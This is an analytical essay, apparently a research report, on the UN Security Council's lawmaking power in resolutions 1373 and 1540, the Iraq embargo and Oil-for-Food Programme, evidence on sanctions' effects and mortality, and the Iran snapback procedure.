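The Charter neither gives the Council an express power to legislate nor denies it one. Hou treats this silence as permission, but that inference is too hasty because the Council has only the powers a treaty gives it. Wood and Sthoeger make a better argument in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*. They point out that a breach of the peace or an act of aggression is likely to be a specific event, but a threat need not be. If terrorism in general is a threat, the Council may respond with general measures, particularly when a treaty would take too long. Wood wrote in the 1990s that the Council "does not lay down new rules of general application", but he now explains that he was describing its practice at the time, not a legal limit.

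Eric Rosand, then a US government lawyer, defended Council lawmaking as a way to fill gaps in the law. In a passage that Hinojosa Martínez quotes, he reasons that few people would object if the Council found one country's weak counter-terrorism laws to be a threat and ordered that country to improve them. Since the terrorist threat is global, he thought it logical to give every state the same order. Treaty-making can be slow, which gives him some support. Governments spent ten years negotiating a UN convention against mercenaries, and it took almost twelve more to come into force. But the argument is mostly practical, as Rosand himself admitted, and the Charter doesn't necessarily grant the Council a power just because it would be useful in an emergency.

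Musmeci agrees with lawyers who think the Council may enforce peace in particular situations but may not write rules that apply indefinitely. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a dissenting judge in the Namibia case, likewise said that states created the Council "to keep the peace, not to change the world order". The Charter gives the job of developing international law to the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations.

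When the Council makes law, other states lose the legal equality they normally have as lawmakers, along with their ability to refuse to sign a treaty or persistently object to a new custom (Marschik 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislator*). Defenders can answer that all members consented to the Council's decisions when they joined the UN. The German lawyer Christian Tomuschat, whom Hinojosa Martínez quotes, finds that answer less convincing as more time passes since a state joined.

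Talmon accepts Council legislation within limits, which Musmeci and Hinojosa Martínez set out. The measures must be genuinely linked to keeping the peace and proportionate to the threat. The Council may not impose general arms control, because under Article 26 it draws up plans for regulating armaments and submits them to the members. States outside the Council should also be able to give their views before it legislates.

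Resolution 1540 meets these criteria fairly well. The Council consulted widely, and the duties concern non-state actors and don't restrict states' own arsenals. Resolution 1373 fails on consultation, although the legal basis for requiring it is thin. Article 31 lets a state join the Council's discussions when its interests are "specially affected", a phrase that fits poorly with a rule that affects every state.

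Proportionality is a problem for both resolutions because neither has an end date. Talmon notes that a Council measure normally lapses once it has achieved its purpose, but nobody can say when the fight against terrorism or proliferation will be over. The Council could have set a time limit and renewed it, as it did in 2002 and 2003 when it shielded peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court for twelve months at a time.

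Tsagourias (2011), in *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, doubts that legal limits can restrain the Council, because the UN has no enforceable criteria and no compulsory court. He proposes the principle of subsidiarity, used in the European Union, under which the higher authority acts only where it is better placed than the lower one. The Council would have to ask whether states could deal with the problem themselves, and would leave them as much freedom as possible in carrying out its rules.

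This is sensible advice, and the gap that resolution 1540 filled is a good example of a problem that one careless state can create for all the others. Its legal basis is less secure, because Tsagourias bases the principle on Article 2(7), whose protection of domestic affairs does not extend to enforcement under Chapter VII.

In a more recent article, *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, Wang (2025) rejects the whole idea of a legislative power, arguing that neither a broad reading of Chapter VII nor the picture of the UN as a world government can support it. Yet Wang holds that resolutions 1373 and 1540 still bind states. Wang considers them cases of *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a real power for a purpose it was not meant for, which in Wang's view does not put them beyond the Council's powers. This position avoids the conclusion that two decades of counter-terrorism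 law had no valid basis. But it gives objectors little of what they would want, since states must still obey the resolutions even if the Council misused its authority.

Wang also argues that the Council learned from resolution 1540 and has largely stopped legislating over the past decade. That seems overstated, since Musmeci's examples run to 2019.

### Whether acceptance can cure an overreach

Those examples mostly concern foreign terrorist fighters, people who travel abroad to carry out or train for terrorism. The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2178 in September 2014, as Islamic State was drawing recruits to Syria and Iraq. It requires states to prosecute people who travel, try to travel or pay for others to travel for terrorist purposes, and to keep suspected fighters from entering. Resolution 2396 of December 2017 added duties to collect airline passengers' details before they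 arrive, to develop the capacity to analyse their booking records, and to gather biometric data such as fingerprints. According to Musmeci, no treaty had covered these matters, so the Council was making new rules rather than speeding up the application of existing ones.

More than 100 states nevertheless backed resolution 2178, and 66 sponsored resolution 2396. Egypt complained about "new and costly obligations on all States", but Musmeci found no government that challenged the Council's right to legislate. He concludes that the Council lacked this power in 2001 but that states have since accepted a reading of Article 41 that includes it. He relies on a rule of treaty law under which the parties' later practice can show how they understand a provision. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about abstentions.

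The argument has support from 1945. A committee at San Francisco expected each UN body to interpret its own part of the Charter, but added that an interpretation would bind no one unless it was "generally acceptable". Acceptance therefore matters, but the committee's statement leaves open how to recognise it. Musmeci relies on speeches in Council meetings, in which governments praised a policy they liked and seldom discussed the law. Compliance is also ambiguous evidence of acceptance, since a state may obey only because it believes Article 25 requires it to.

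Musmeci limits the accepted power to terrorism and excludes resolution 1540 because so many states opposed it in 2004 or called it exceptional. Wood and Sthoeger think states in that debate mostly questioned whether the Council should legislate, not whether it could, and they note that almost all states now try to comply. Their account is too generous to the Council, since Indonesia and Iran explicitly made the legal objection. But Musmeci's account is out of date in at least one respect. In February 2026 India, the leading critic in 2004, held the second of its annual courses on resolution 1540 for Asian and African officials, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office.

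India can accept the duties in resolution 1540 without accepting that the Council may impose others like them. States' acceptance has probably put these particular resolutions beyond serious legal challenge, but it is much weaker evidence of a general power to legislate, since many of the states that accepted resolution 1540 did so on the understanding that it was an exception. Wood and Sthoeger, who think the power exists, warn against using it routinely because states that found the Council overbearing might stop complying.

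### Reports and compliance

By April 2006, two years after resolution 1540, 62 states had not sent the committee a report, but the number had fallen to eight by March 2026. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) counts 185 states that have submitted initial reports and 157 that have named a contact point, an official who deals with the committee.

A report is a government's own description of its laws, so it can be accurate and still show little about whether customs officers inspect cargo or prosecutors bring cases, and an initial report may be twenty years old. The committee's checklist is also long. Wang cites a 2016 total of 64,076 possible measures across the UN's membership, or 332 for each state. UNODA reports as progress that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have enacted export control legislation. That leaves five without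 it 22 years after the Council required effective export controls. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists are not enough to show that a system works.

The committee has limited means of finding out more. Its expert group should have nine members but had six in March 2026. The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wants them under the committee's strict direction. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals, and the United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee has until December 2027 to complete a full review of how states have carried out the resolution, but even a thorough review could not establish how many attacks the resolution has prevented.

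The counter-terrorism resolutions have a similar record. The 1999 financing convention had 188 parties by 2023, up from four, and Musmeci credits resolution 1373 with the increase. But Hinojosa Martínez found that states often filled their reports to the committee with political opinions, and the committee's main job became arranging technical help. Kyrgyzstan used its fourth report to ask for three computers, three printers and a fax machine so that its parliament could draft the required laws. In 2019 UN monitors judged that only 65 states, about a third of the membership, generally complied with the rules on passenger data.

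Musmeci calls such shortfalls the main sign of protest against the newer resolutions. Some governments do refuse to share information because they suspect political motives. But he also reports that others lack the money and expertise to comply, so not every shortfall is a protest.

### Terrorism without a definition

Because the Council required states to punish terrorism without defining it, each government could apply its own definition. Musmeci suggests that this helps explain why the later resolutions met so little resistance, since governments could use them against opponents at home. Resolution 2178 made that easier by covering all forms of terrorism, not only international terrorism. A government accused of violating human rights could also reply that the Council had ordered it to act, and that the order took precedence under Article 103.

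The evidence that governments did this consists mostly of expert warnings. When the Council adopted resolution 2178, Martin Scheinin, a former UN human rights investigator, wrote that states apply "notoriously wide, vague or abusive definitions of terrorism". Ní Aoláin, who later held the same UN post, warned in 2018 that governments might use the resolutions to target "those who disagree with them". Both know the practice well, but Musmeci quotes them without giving cases in which a government prosecuted a critic under a law it passed because of the Council. The conviction figures from Turkey and China do not establish that link either. It is reasonable to think the Council gave such governments legal cover, but the number of prosecutions that resulted is unknown.

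The Council responded to the criticism in resolution 2178 by telling states to respect human rights, humanitarian and refugee law as they carried out their duties, which weakens the excuse under Article 103. Resolution 1373 leaves each state to decide whose assets to freeze, so independent courts can also review that choice without questioning the Council. An EU court did so in 2006 when it annulled a freeze on an Iranian opposition group's assets. Neither protection is of much use to people in countries without independent courts.

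A binding definition of terrorism would have limited the abuse more directly. The Council described terrorism in resolution 1566 of October 2004, but the delegates negotiating a general convention in the General Assembly treated its wording as irrelevant. Their negotiations had begun in 2000, and disagreement over the definition was still the main obstacle in 2008. If the Council had insisted on a definition in September 2001, it probably could not have adopted resolution 1373 two days after the United States circulated the draft.

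## Do UN sanctions work, and what do they cost civilians?

Sanctions are the Council's main way of enforcing its decisions short of war. The embargo on Iraq, which lasted from August 1990 to May 2003, was the harshest the Council has imposed. It helped keep Iraq disarmed and left many Iraqis poorer and hungrier. The best-known estimate of its death toll, half a million children, came from a survey that Saddam Hussein's government appears to have rigged.

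### From Kuwait to disarmament

The Council imposed the embargo to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The embargo failed to do this, and the Iraqi army left only when a US-led coalition drove it out in February 1991. The Council then used the embargo to make Iraq disarm. *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and set up a Special Commission to carry out inspections. Iraq also had to give up its nuclear weapons programme.

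The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The ban on selling goods to Iraq had a vaguer end point, since the Council would review it every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". Council members exempted food at once, but Iraq had little money to buy any without oil sales.

Iraq had reason to doubt this bargain. Lifting the oil ban required a new Council decision, which the United States or Britain could veto. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq disarmed. A government has little to gain by complying if it expects sanctions to continue whatever it does.

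The Council had reason to distrust Iraq too. Iraqi officials hid a biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and revealed details of them. His disclosures led the Council to postpone indefinitely any easing of the embargo, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The UN Secretary-General had appointed the committee, led by former US central bank chairman Paul Volcker, to investigate alleged corruption in the relief programme for Iraq.

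### Oil-for-Food

Iraq imported roughly 70 percent of its food when the embargo began (Dyson and Cetorelli 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). In 1991 the Council twice offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine. Iraq refused, officially because the terms infringed its sovereignty, but also because its leaders feared that relief would weaken the pressure to lift sanctions altogether. It did not accept a revised offer until May 1996, and the first goods arrived in March 1997. The Iraqi government therefore shares the blame for the preceding years, when hunger was worst.

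The Oil-for-Food Programme was supposed to keep Saddam from controlling the oil money. Iraq chose its customers, and UN oil experts checked the price. The buyer paid into an account that the UN controlled at a French bank. Iraq then ordered goods that the Secretary-General had approved in advance, and UN staff and the Council's sanctions committee reviewed the contracts. Inspectors checked the goods at the border, and the bank paid the supplier. A little over half the money went to central and southern Iraq, where the government handed out the goods. Another 13 percent went to the Kurdish north, where UN agencies ran the programme, and 25 to 30 percent went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The rest mostly covered administration and weapons inspections.

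The Council capped Iraq's oil sales under the Oil-for-Food Programme at $2 billion every 180 days, more than doubled the cap in 1998 and removed it in December 1999. By 2003 Iraq had sold more than $64 billion of oil, and the programme had spent nearly $37 billion on food, medicine and equipment.

Any member of the sanctions committee could put a contract on hold, so goods could be delayed even when there was money to pay for them. Members often cited missing technical details or a possible military use. According to UN News' *Iraq*, one week's new holds covered water pumps, generators, laboratory equipment and diesel locomotives, and brought the total value of contracts on hold to $3.7 billion. *Washington Blocks* (Reuters, 2002) reported that the total had reached a record $5.3 billion by February 2002, and that the United States was blocking nearly all of it. That is about a seventh of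 what the programme spent on goods in total.

Some of these goods could have served a weapons programme. But a country with wrecked water and power systems also needed pumps and generators, and the committee had no quick way to weigh one risk against the other. In May 2002, only a year before the embargo ended, the Council introduced a list of goods that needed close review and made it easier to import the rest, as a report of the sanctions committee to the UN Security Council (2003) describes.

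### Kickbacks and smuggling

Letting Iraq choose its trading partners allowed it to reward friends and collect bribes. It favoured companies from Russia, France and China, the permanent members most sympathetic to ending sanctions. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil. From late 2000, Iraq also made oil buyers pay a secret surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel, into its bank accounts abroad or in cash at its embassies.

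Suppliers of goods paid more. Iraq usually demanded 10 percent of a contract's value for "after-sales service" that nobody provided, and added inflated transport charges. Suppliers could recover the money by raising their prices, so the relief account paid for the bribes. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 suppliers and surcharges to those of 139 oil buyers. It cautioned that an agent may sometimes have paid without the company's knowledge.

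| Iraq's illicit income, 1997 to 2003 | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan outside the programme | 3.4 |
| Oil sold to Syria | 3.1 |
| Oil sold to Turkey and Egypt | 0.9 |
| Other cross-border oil sales | 1.0 |
| Kickbacks on relief goods | 1.6 |
| Surcharges on programme oil | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.2 |

Kickbacks under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme caused the scandal, but Iraq made more than four times as much by selling oil outside the programme. Council members knew about most of that trade. The United States tolerated sales to Jordan and Turkey, while Russia and France were reluctant to act on sales to Syria. Syria joined the Council in 2002 and could then block any inquiry into its oil pipeline from Iraq.

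In 2001 and 2002 UN staff sent the sanctions committee at least seventy reports of contracts with suspicious prices, and members appear to have held up only one of those contracts over its price. Yet in the same period they were blocking billions of dollars' worth of civilian equipment. The surcharges may have hurt civilians most through lost trade, since many buyers stayed away when Iraq first insisted on them. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that the fall in exports cost the programme more than $2 billion in three months, which is more than Iraq collected from surcharges and kickbacks together.

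### How many children died?

In 1995 Iraqi government staff interviewed families in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and researchers used the results to suggest that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. Interviewers went back in 1996 and 1997 with international supervisors. Mothers did not confirm many of the reported deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths, but this correction attracted little attention.

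UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a far larger survey in 1999. Junior doctors and medical graduates collected full birth histories from mothers, and an independent panel found no problems with the work. In the survey's results for central and southern Iraq, deaths before the age of five rose from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF announced that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That comparison counts deaths from the 1991 war, the uprisings after it and the bombed water system along with any from sanctions, so it would not have shown that sanctions killed half a million children even if the data had been sound.

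The results of three large surveys since the fall of Saddam are very different from the 1999 results. Dyson and Cetorelli, demographic researchers at the London School of Economics, compared them.

| Survey | Who ran it | Households | Deaths under five per 1,000 births, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, centre and south | UNICEF with Saddam's government | 24,000 | 131 |
| 2004, all Iraq | UN Development Programme, with Norwegian help | 21,000 | About 40 |
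| 2006, all Iraq | UNICEF and Iraq's health ministry | 18,000 | About 40 |
| 2011, all Iraq | UNICEF and Iraq's health ministry | About 36,000 | About 40 |

The later surveys show a slight rise in 1991, nowhere near a doubling. Faulty memory is unlikely to explain this. Mothers tend to leave out deaths from long ago, which would remove more deaths from the 1980s than from the 1990s and so should exaggerate a jump in 1991, not hide it. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that mothers were leaving out deaths and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rate still came out low.

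The 1999 results look odd in other ways. Child mortality stayed high only in the centre and south, where Saddam's government supplied the field staff. In the Kurdish north, where UNICEF supervised the survey directly, it fell from 128 per 1,000 in 1991 to 68 in 1993. The north had other advantages, including the departure of Saddam's army, so the gap alone doesn't prove much. It is harder to explain why child mortality in the centre and south kept rising, reaching 142 in 1998, when Oil-for-Food had already improved the food supply.

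Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the survey to get sanctions lifted, and call the deception "beyond doubt". The evidence that the huge rise in child mortality never happened is very strong. Dyson and Cetorelli are less sure how the government rigged the survey. They suggest either tampering during data entry or pressure on the interviewers, but produce no document or witness. Dyson had already called the rise doubtful in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), when only two of the later surveys were available. That year, UN demographers raised their estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 from 57 years to 70, without much publicity.

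Both sides had relied on the false numbers. Opponents of sanctions used them to argue for ending the embargo. Its defenders pointed to the better figures reported for the north, which was under the same embargo, as proof that Saddam was to blame. That comparison is invalid because it depended on the same false numbers. Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister at the time of the 2003 invasion, told the official inquiry into the war in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40 because Saddam had been removed.

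*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the Geneva advocacy group GICJ, rejects the new findings and says that Iraqis held funeral processions for children almost daily. That may be true, but it cannot settle the matter, because Blair's figures imply nearly 700,000 births a year, and even a rate of 40 deaths per 1,000 births would mean about 75 child deaths a day.

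The embargo may have caused deaths even without a sudden rise in child mortality. Iraq's rate stalled while rates in neighbouring countries kept falling, and sanctions may explain some of the difference. If Iraq's rate would have averaged 30 per 1,000 without sanctions instead of 40, the difference would be 7,000 deaths a year, based on 700,000 annual births, or about 90,000 over the whole embargo. Nobody can measure what the rate would have been without sanctions, and Iraq's progress had already slowed in the early 1980s, during the war with Iran. The eight researchers who studied the programme's effects for Volcker's committee estimated up to 68,000 extra child deaths between 1991 and 1995. They assumed an underlying rate of about 85 per 1,000, well above what later surveys indicate, so their figure is also uncertain.

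### The hardship that remains

Much of the other evidence of suffering remains credible. The same eight researchers estimated that average food supplies had fallen below 2,000 calories a person a day by 1994–95 and recovered to between 2,500 and 3,000 once Oil-for-Food deliveries began. In the centre and south, the share of young children too short for their age, a sign of long-term malnutrition and illness, rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996, then fell to about 22 percent by 1999. Iraqi officials also had a motive to exaggerate malnutrition, but a government trying to discredit the sanctions is unlikely to have invented the improvement.

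Public services collapsed along with incomes. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites a 2003 analysis by Iraq's health ministry, which found that health care funding fell by 90 percent during the 1990s. Output per person had already dropped by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, before the Council acted. Coalition bombing wrecked water and sewage plants in 1991. Sanctions made it harder to pay for repairs, and the committee's holds delayed equipment even after Iraq had money. Diarrhoeal disease was a major problem throughout the 1990s.

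Relief also gave Saddam more control over Iraqis in the centre and south, because most of them depended on rations that the government distributed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and when do sanctions work?* cites Iraq in the 1990s as an example of a wider pattern in which authoritarian rulers shift the losses from sanctions onto their opponents and reward their supporters.

### What the embargo achieved

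Iraq's weapons programmes did end. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by 1996. It also found that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. Volcker's committee credited Oil-for-Food with keeping the sanctions in place long enough to help stop him from doing so.

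It is hard to say how much of this the embargo achieved, because inspections, the 1991 war and later air strikes also contributed. Iraq destroyed most of its weapons in 1991, before the worst of the hunger, so their destruction can't justify what civilians went through in 1995. After 1991, the Council mainly gained control over Iraq's money. The UN account kept tens of billions of dollars from a government that wanted to rearm, although about $10 billion reached it by other routes.

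Narrower sanctions might have given the Council the same control over Iraq with less harm to civilians. They would have banned weapons and the means to make them, kept oil revenue under UN control, and improved border checks. In mid-2001 Britain and the United States proposed controls on Iraq's border trade, but China, France and Russia opposed them, and Iraq's neighbours did not want to give up a profitable trade. The Council also had no reliable way to tell whether sanctions had worked, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

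### Targeted sanctions and the humanitarian exemption

The reports from Iraq changed how the Council uses sanctions, even though the most influential one was false. The Council has imposed no new comprehensive embargo since 1994, although its measures against North Korea come close. It has relied instead on targeted sanctions, which United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) describes as aimed at particular people, groups, sectors or regions instead of a whole population.

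Targeted sanctions can still have wide effects. When the Council freezes the assets of an armed group that controls territory, an aid agency may break the law by paying the group's road tolls or port fees. Banks may refuse the agency's transfers because a mistake could cost them far more than they earn from the business.

In resolution 2664 of December 2022, the Council exempted humanitarian work from the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes. Fourteen members voted in favour, and India abstained because it was concerned that terrorist groups would exploit the exemption. The aid organisations covered by the resolution, along with their staff and suppliers, can now provide money, goods and services for humanitarian aid and other basic needs without first asking a sanctions committee. For the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, the exemption initially ran for two years, but in December 2024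 the Council extended it without an end date.

The exemption removes the need to get permission, a requirement that caused long delays in Iraq. But it applies only to asset freezes, so an aid agency may still need approval to ship goods that a trade ban covers, as in North Korea. It also does little about lost income, which kept Iraqis hungry even when food imports were legal.

### How often sanctions succeed

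The most detailed study of UN targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a project of more than fifty scholars and officials that the Geneva Graduate Institute hosted from 2009 to 2016. Its researchers divided the sanctions on each country into episodes because the Council often changes its aims and measures. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, a Consortium paper, counts 56 episodes and lists more than 280 variables for each.

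The researchers judged success separately for three purposes. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour, as when the Council wanted Libya to hand over the Lockerbie suspects. They can constrain a target by making money or weapons harder to get, which is the more realistic aim against al-Qaeda. They can also signal that a government or group has broken an international norm. Biersteker, who helped to lead the Consortium, and van Bergeijk report that UN sanctions coerced effectively 10 percent of the time, and constrained or signalled effectively 27 percent of the time.

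Judging sanctions separately by purpose is more useful than asking whether they "work". In Iraq, for example, the embargo failed to coerce Saddam into leaving Kuwait but later constrained him. The percentages are less precise than they look, though. Even if all 56 episodes had coercion as an aim, 10 percent would be about six successes, and recoding three more as successes would raise the rate to 16 percent. Success in signalling is also easier to claim than success in coercion, because whether a message reached its audience is largely a matter of judgement, while anyone can see whether Libya has handed over two suspects.

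The success rates also do not isolate the effect of sanctions. The Council almost always combines sanctions with mediation, peacekeepers, prosecutions or threats of force, so when a rebel group signs a peace deal, researchers have to judge how much the sanctions contributed. To measure this properly, they would need to know how often similar targets give way without sanctions. A 10 percent success rate would be impressive if those targets gave way 2 percent of the time, but would mean sanctions had achieved nothing if they gave way 10 percent of the time. Researchers have no such comparison group, because the Council does not choose its targets at random.

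The rates are also distorted because a government that gives in to a threat never appears on a list of sanctioned countries, so the list overrepresents stubborn targets. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think threats work better than sanctions themselves, and mention reports that the prospect of sanctions helped persuade Yemen's President Saleh to step down in 2012 and South Sudan's President Kiir to sign a peace agreement in 2015. This suggests that the Council's power to impose sanctions is more effective than the 10 percent figure indicates. It is hard to say how much more, since nobody has a complete list of threats, including the ones that governments ignored.

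The same caution applies to their finding that sanctions work best early. In a wider database of nearly 200 cases, which includes sanctions imposed by individual governments, about 40 percent of the successes came in the first year, while more than 60 percent of the failures lasted over three years. Targets do adapt by finding new suppliers and moving workers and capital into other industries. But governments normally lift successful sanctions, so long-running cases will mostly be failures whether or not time weakens the pressure.

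Their other conditions are more useful for designing sanctions. Sanctions tend to work better when the target traded heavily with the states imposing them, many states take part, and the demand is narrow enough to meet. In the wider database, nearly half of sanctions succeeded when trade with the sanctioning states had been worth more than 10 percent of the target's economy, compared with a third overall. Rulers who fear for their lives if they comply and groups fighting for an ideology rarely give in.

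The Consortium completed its database in 2013, so these results leave out more than a decade of sanctions. The Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* lists an update planned for 2025–26.

### Deaths from sanctions across countries

Newer research examines the effects of sanctions on mortality across many countries, not only Iraq. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021 and found that sanctions raised mortality among children under five by about 9 percent overall. They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and checked whether deaths rose before sanctions began or only afterwards. Deaths rose afterwards, and the effect generally grew the longer sanctions lasted.

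They attribute about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 to sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed without matching UN sanctions. None of their fourteen main estimates for UN sanctions was statistically significant, and six pointed towards lower mortality.

These results do not show that UN sanctions are harmless. The researchers warn that their data are also compatible with a substantial harmful effect. Their UN category combines the embargo on Iraq with arms bans and asset freezes that could hardly affect a whole country's death rate, so the average is a poor guide to the effects of a comprehensive embargo. They also take their child mortality figures from UN estimates, which presumably no longer include the false jump in Iraq. A plausible reason for the difference between UN and American sanctions is that American sanctions can cut a country off from the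 dollar, and that Washington has sometimes treated economic hardship as a way to force political change.

The figure for unilateral sanctions also calls for caution. Countries under American sanctions are often badly governed or in crisis, and no statistical method can fully separate the effect of sanctions from that of the crisis. Funding for the research came from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that Weisbrot co-directs and that has long criticised US sanctions. Rodríguez has also been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. The team has published its data, so others can test the result.

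Earlier work found that UN sanctions did more harm than American ones. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* (2024), a review of 59 studies, repeats an estimate that UN sanctions shorten life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years. The study that produced this estimate put the effect of American sanctions at about half a year. It covered fewer countries and a shorter period than the later work, so the broad embargoes of the 1990s probably had more influence on its results. Neither the earlier nor the later findings are firm enough to rank UN and American sanctions by the harm they do. Most of the older literature is weaker still. Of the 31 core studies reviewed in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), only one used a quasi-experimental method, which tries to imitate a controlled trial.

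## Do nonproliferation sanctions survive great-power rivalry?

All five permanent members, including China and Russia, voted for every round of the Council's sanctions on Iran and North Korea, from 2006 until the last major resolution on North Korea in December 2017. China and Russia have since fallen out with the Western members over both countries, and Russia has begun buying North Korean weapons. Both sets of sanctions have been hard to abolish, but a single veto stopped the UN's independent monitoring of how states apply them.

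### Six resolutions on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran to the Council in early 2006 after finding that the country had hidden nuclear work for years. The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and bombs need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce either.

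| Resolution | Date | Vote | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14 to 1 | Ordered Iran to suspend enrichment within a month |
| 1737 | December 2006 | Unanimous | Banned supplies for enrichment and missiles, froze the first assets, set up a sanctions committee |
| 1747 | March 2007 | Unanimous | Banned Iranian arms exports |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14 to 0, one abstention | Widened the bans and called for cargo inspections |
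| 1835 | September 2008 | Unanimous | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12 to 2, one abstention | Banned heavy weapons sales to Iran and work on nuclear-capable missiles, created a panel of experts |

Iran kept enriching throughout and maintained that its programme was peaceful. China and Russia voted for resolution 1929, and the two votes against it came from Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own fuel swap with Iran.

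None of the six resolutions stopped Iran from selling oil. The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions on that trade from 2012, so it is hard to say how much the UN measures contributed to the nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran signed the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members, Germany and the EU. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that the deal would remove 98 percent of Iran's enriched uranium, reducing its stockpile from enough for ten bombs to a fraction of what one needs, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, six days after its signing, and lifted its sanctions in January 2016.

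### How snapback works

The Western governments gave up something valuable when they agreed to lift the sanctions. The old measures had no end date, so the United States, Britain and France each had a reverse veto over any repeal. Once the Council had lifted them, bringing them back would normally take a new resolution, and China or Russia could veto that. The negotiators solved the problem by reversing the question that the Council votes on. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, set out the text of the procedure, which has four steps:

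1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal.
2. Within thirty days, the Council votes on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts the draft, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

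To keep the sanctions lifted, Iran's supporters need a draft resolution to pass with nine votes and no veto. A veto therefore restores the sanctions and cannot prevent their return. France, for example, could bring them back alone by making the complaint and then vetoing the draft. The sanctions also return if the draft gets fewer than nine votes, which gives the elected members some influence.

Even a small violation brings back all six resolutions, including the demand that Iran stop enrichment altogether, which is stricter than the deal. The procedure was also due to expire in October 2025 with the rest of resolution 2231, so a government that wanted to use it had to act before then.

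### The failed attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. From 2019, Iran broke the deal's enrichment limits in stages. In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran, and only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting for the draft. Six days later the United States tried to trigger snapback.

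The other governments in the deal answered that a state that had left was no longer a participant. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the Trump administration replied that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement. Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant, and the administration argued that this gave the country "a fixed right" to start the procedure, whatever it did afterwards.

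Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American claim, and the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to act on it. The Council never voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and Washington announced in September that they had therefore returned automatically. Almost every other government continued to treat the sanctions as lifted, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

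The American argument from the text of resolution 2231 was better than its reception suggests. But the episode exposed a weakness in a procedure that was meant to be automatic. Every later step depends on a valid complaint, and the resolution does not specify who decides whether a complaint is valid. In 2020 the other members settled the question by ignoring the American complaint.

### The European trigger

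Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, so the same objection did not apply to them. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments had offered to wait if Iran resumed negotiations, let inspectors back in and accounted for its uranium. They had little time left, because snapback would expire on 18 October and Russia was due to preside over the Council that month.

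As Council president, South Korea put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Three of the nine had vetoes but did not need them, because the draft was five votes short.

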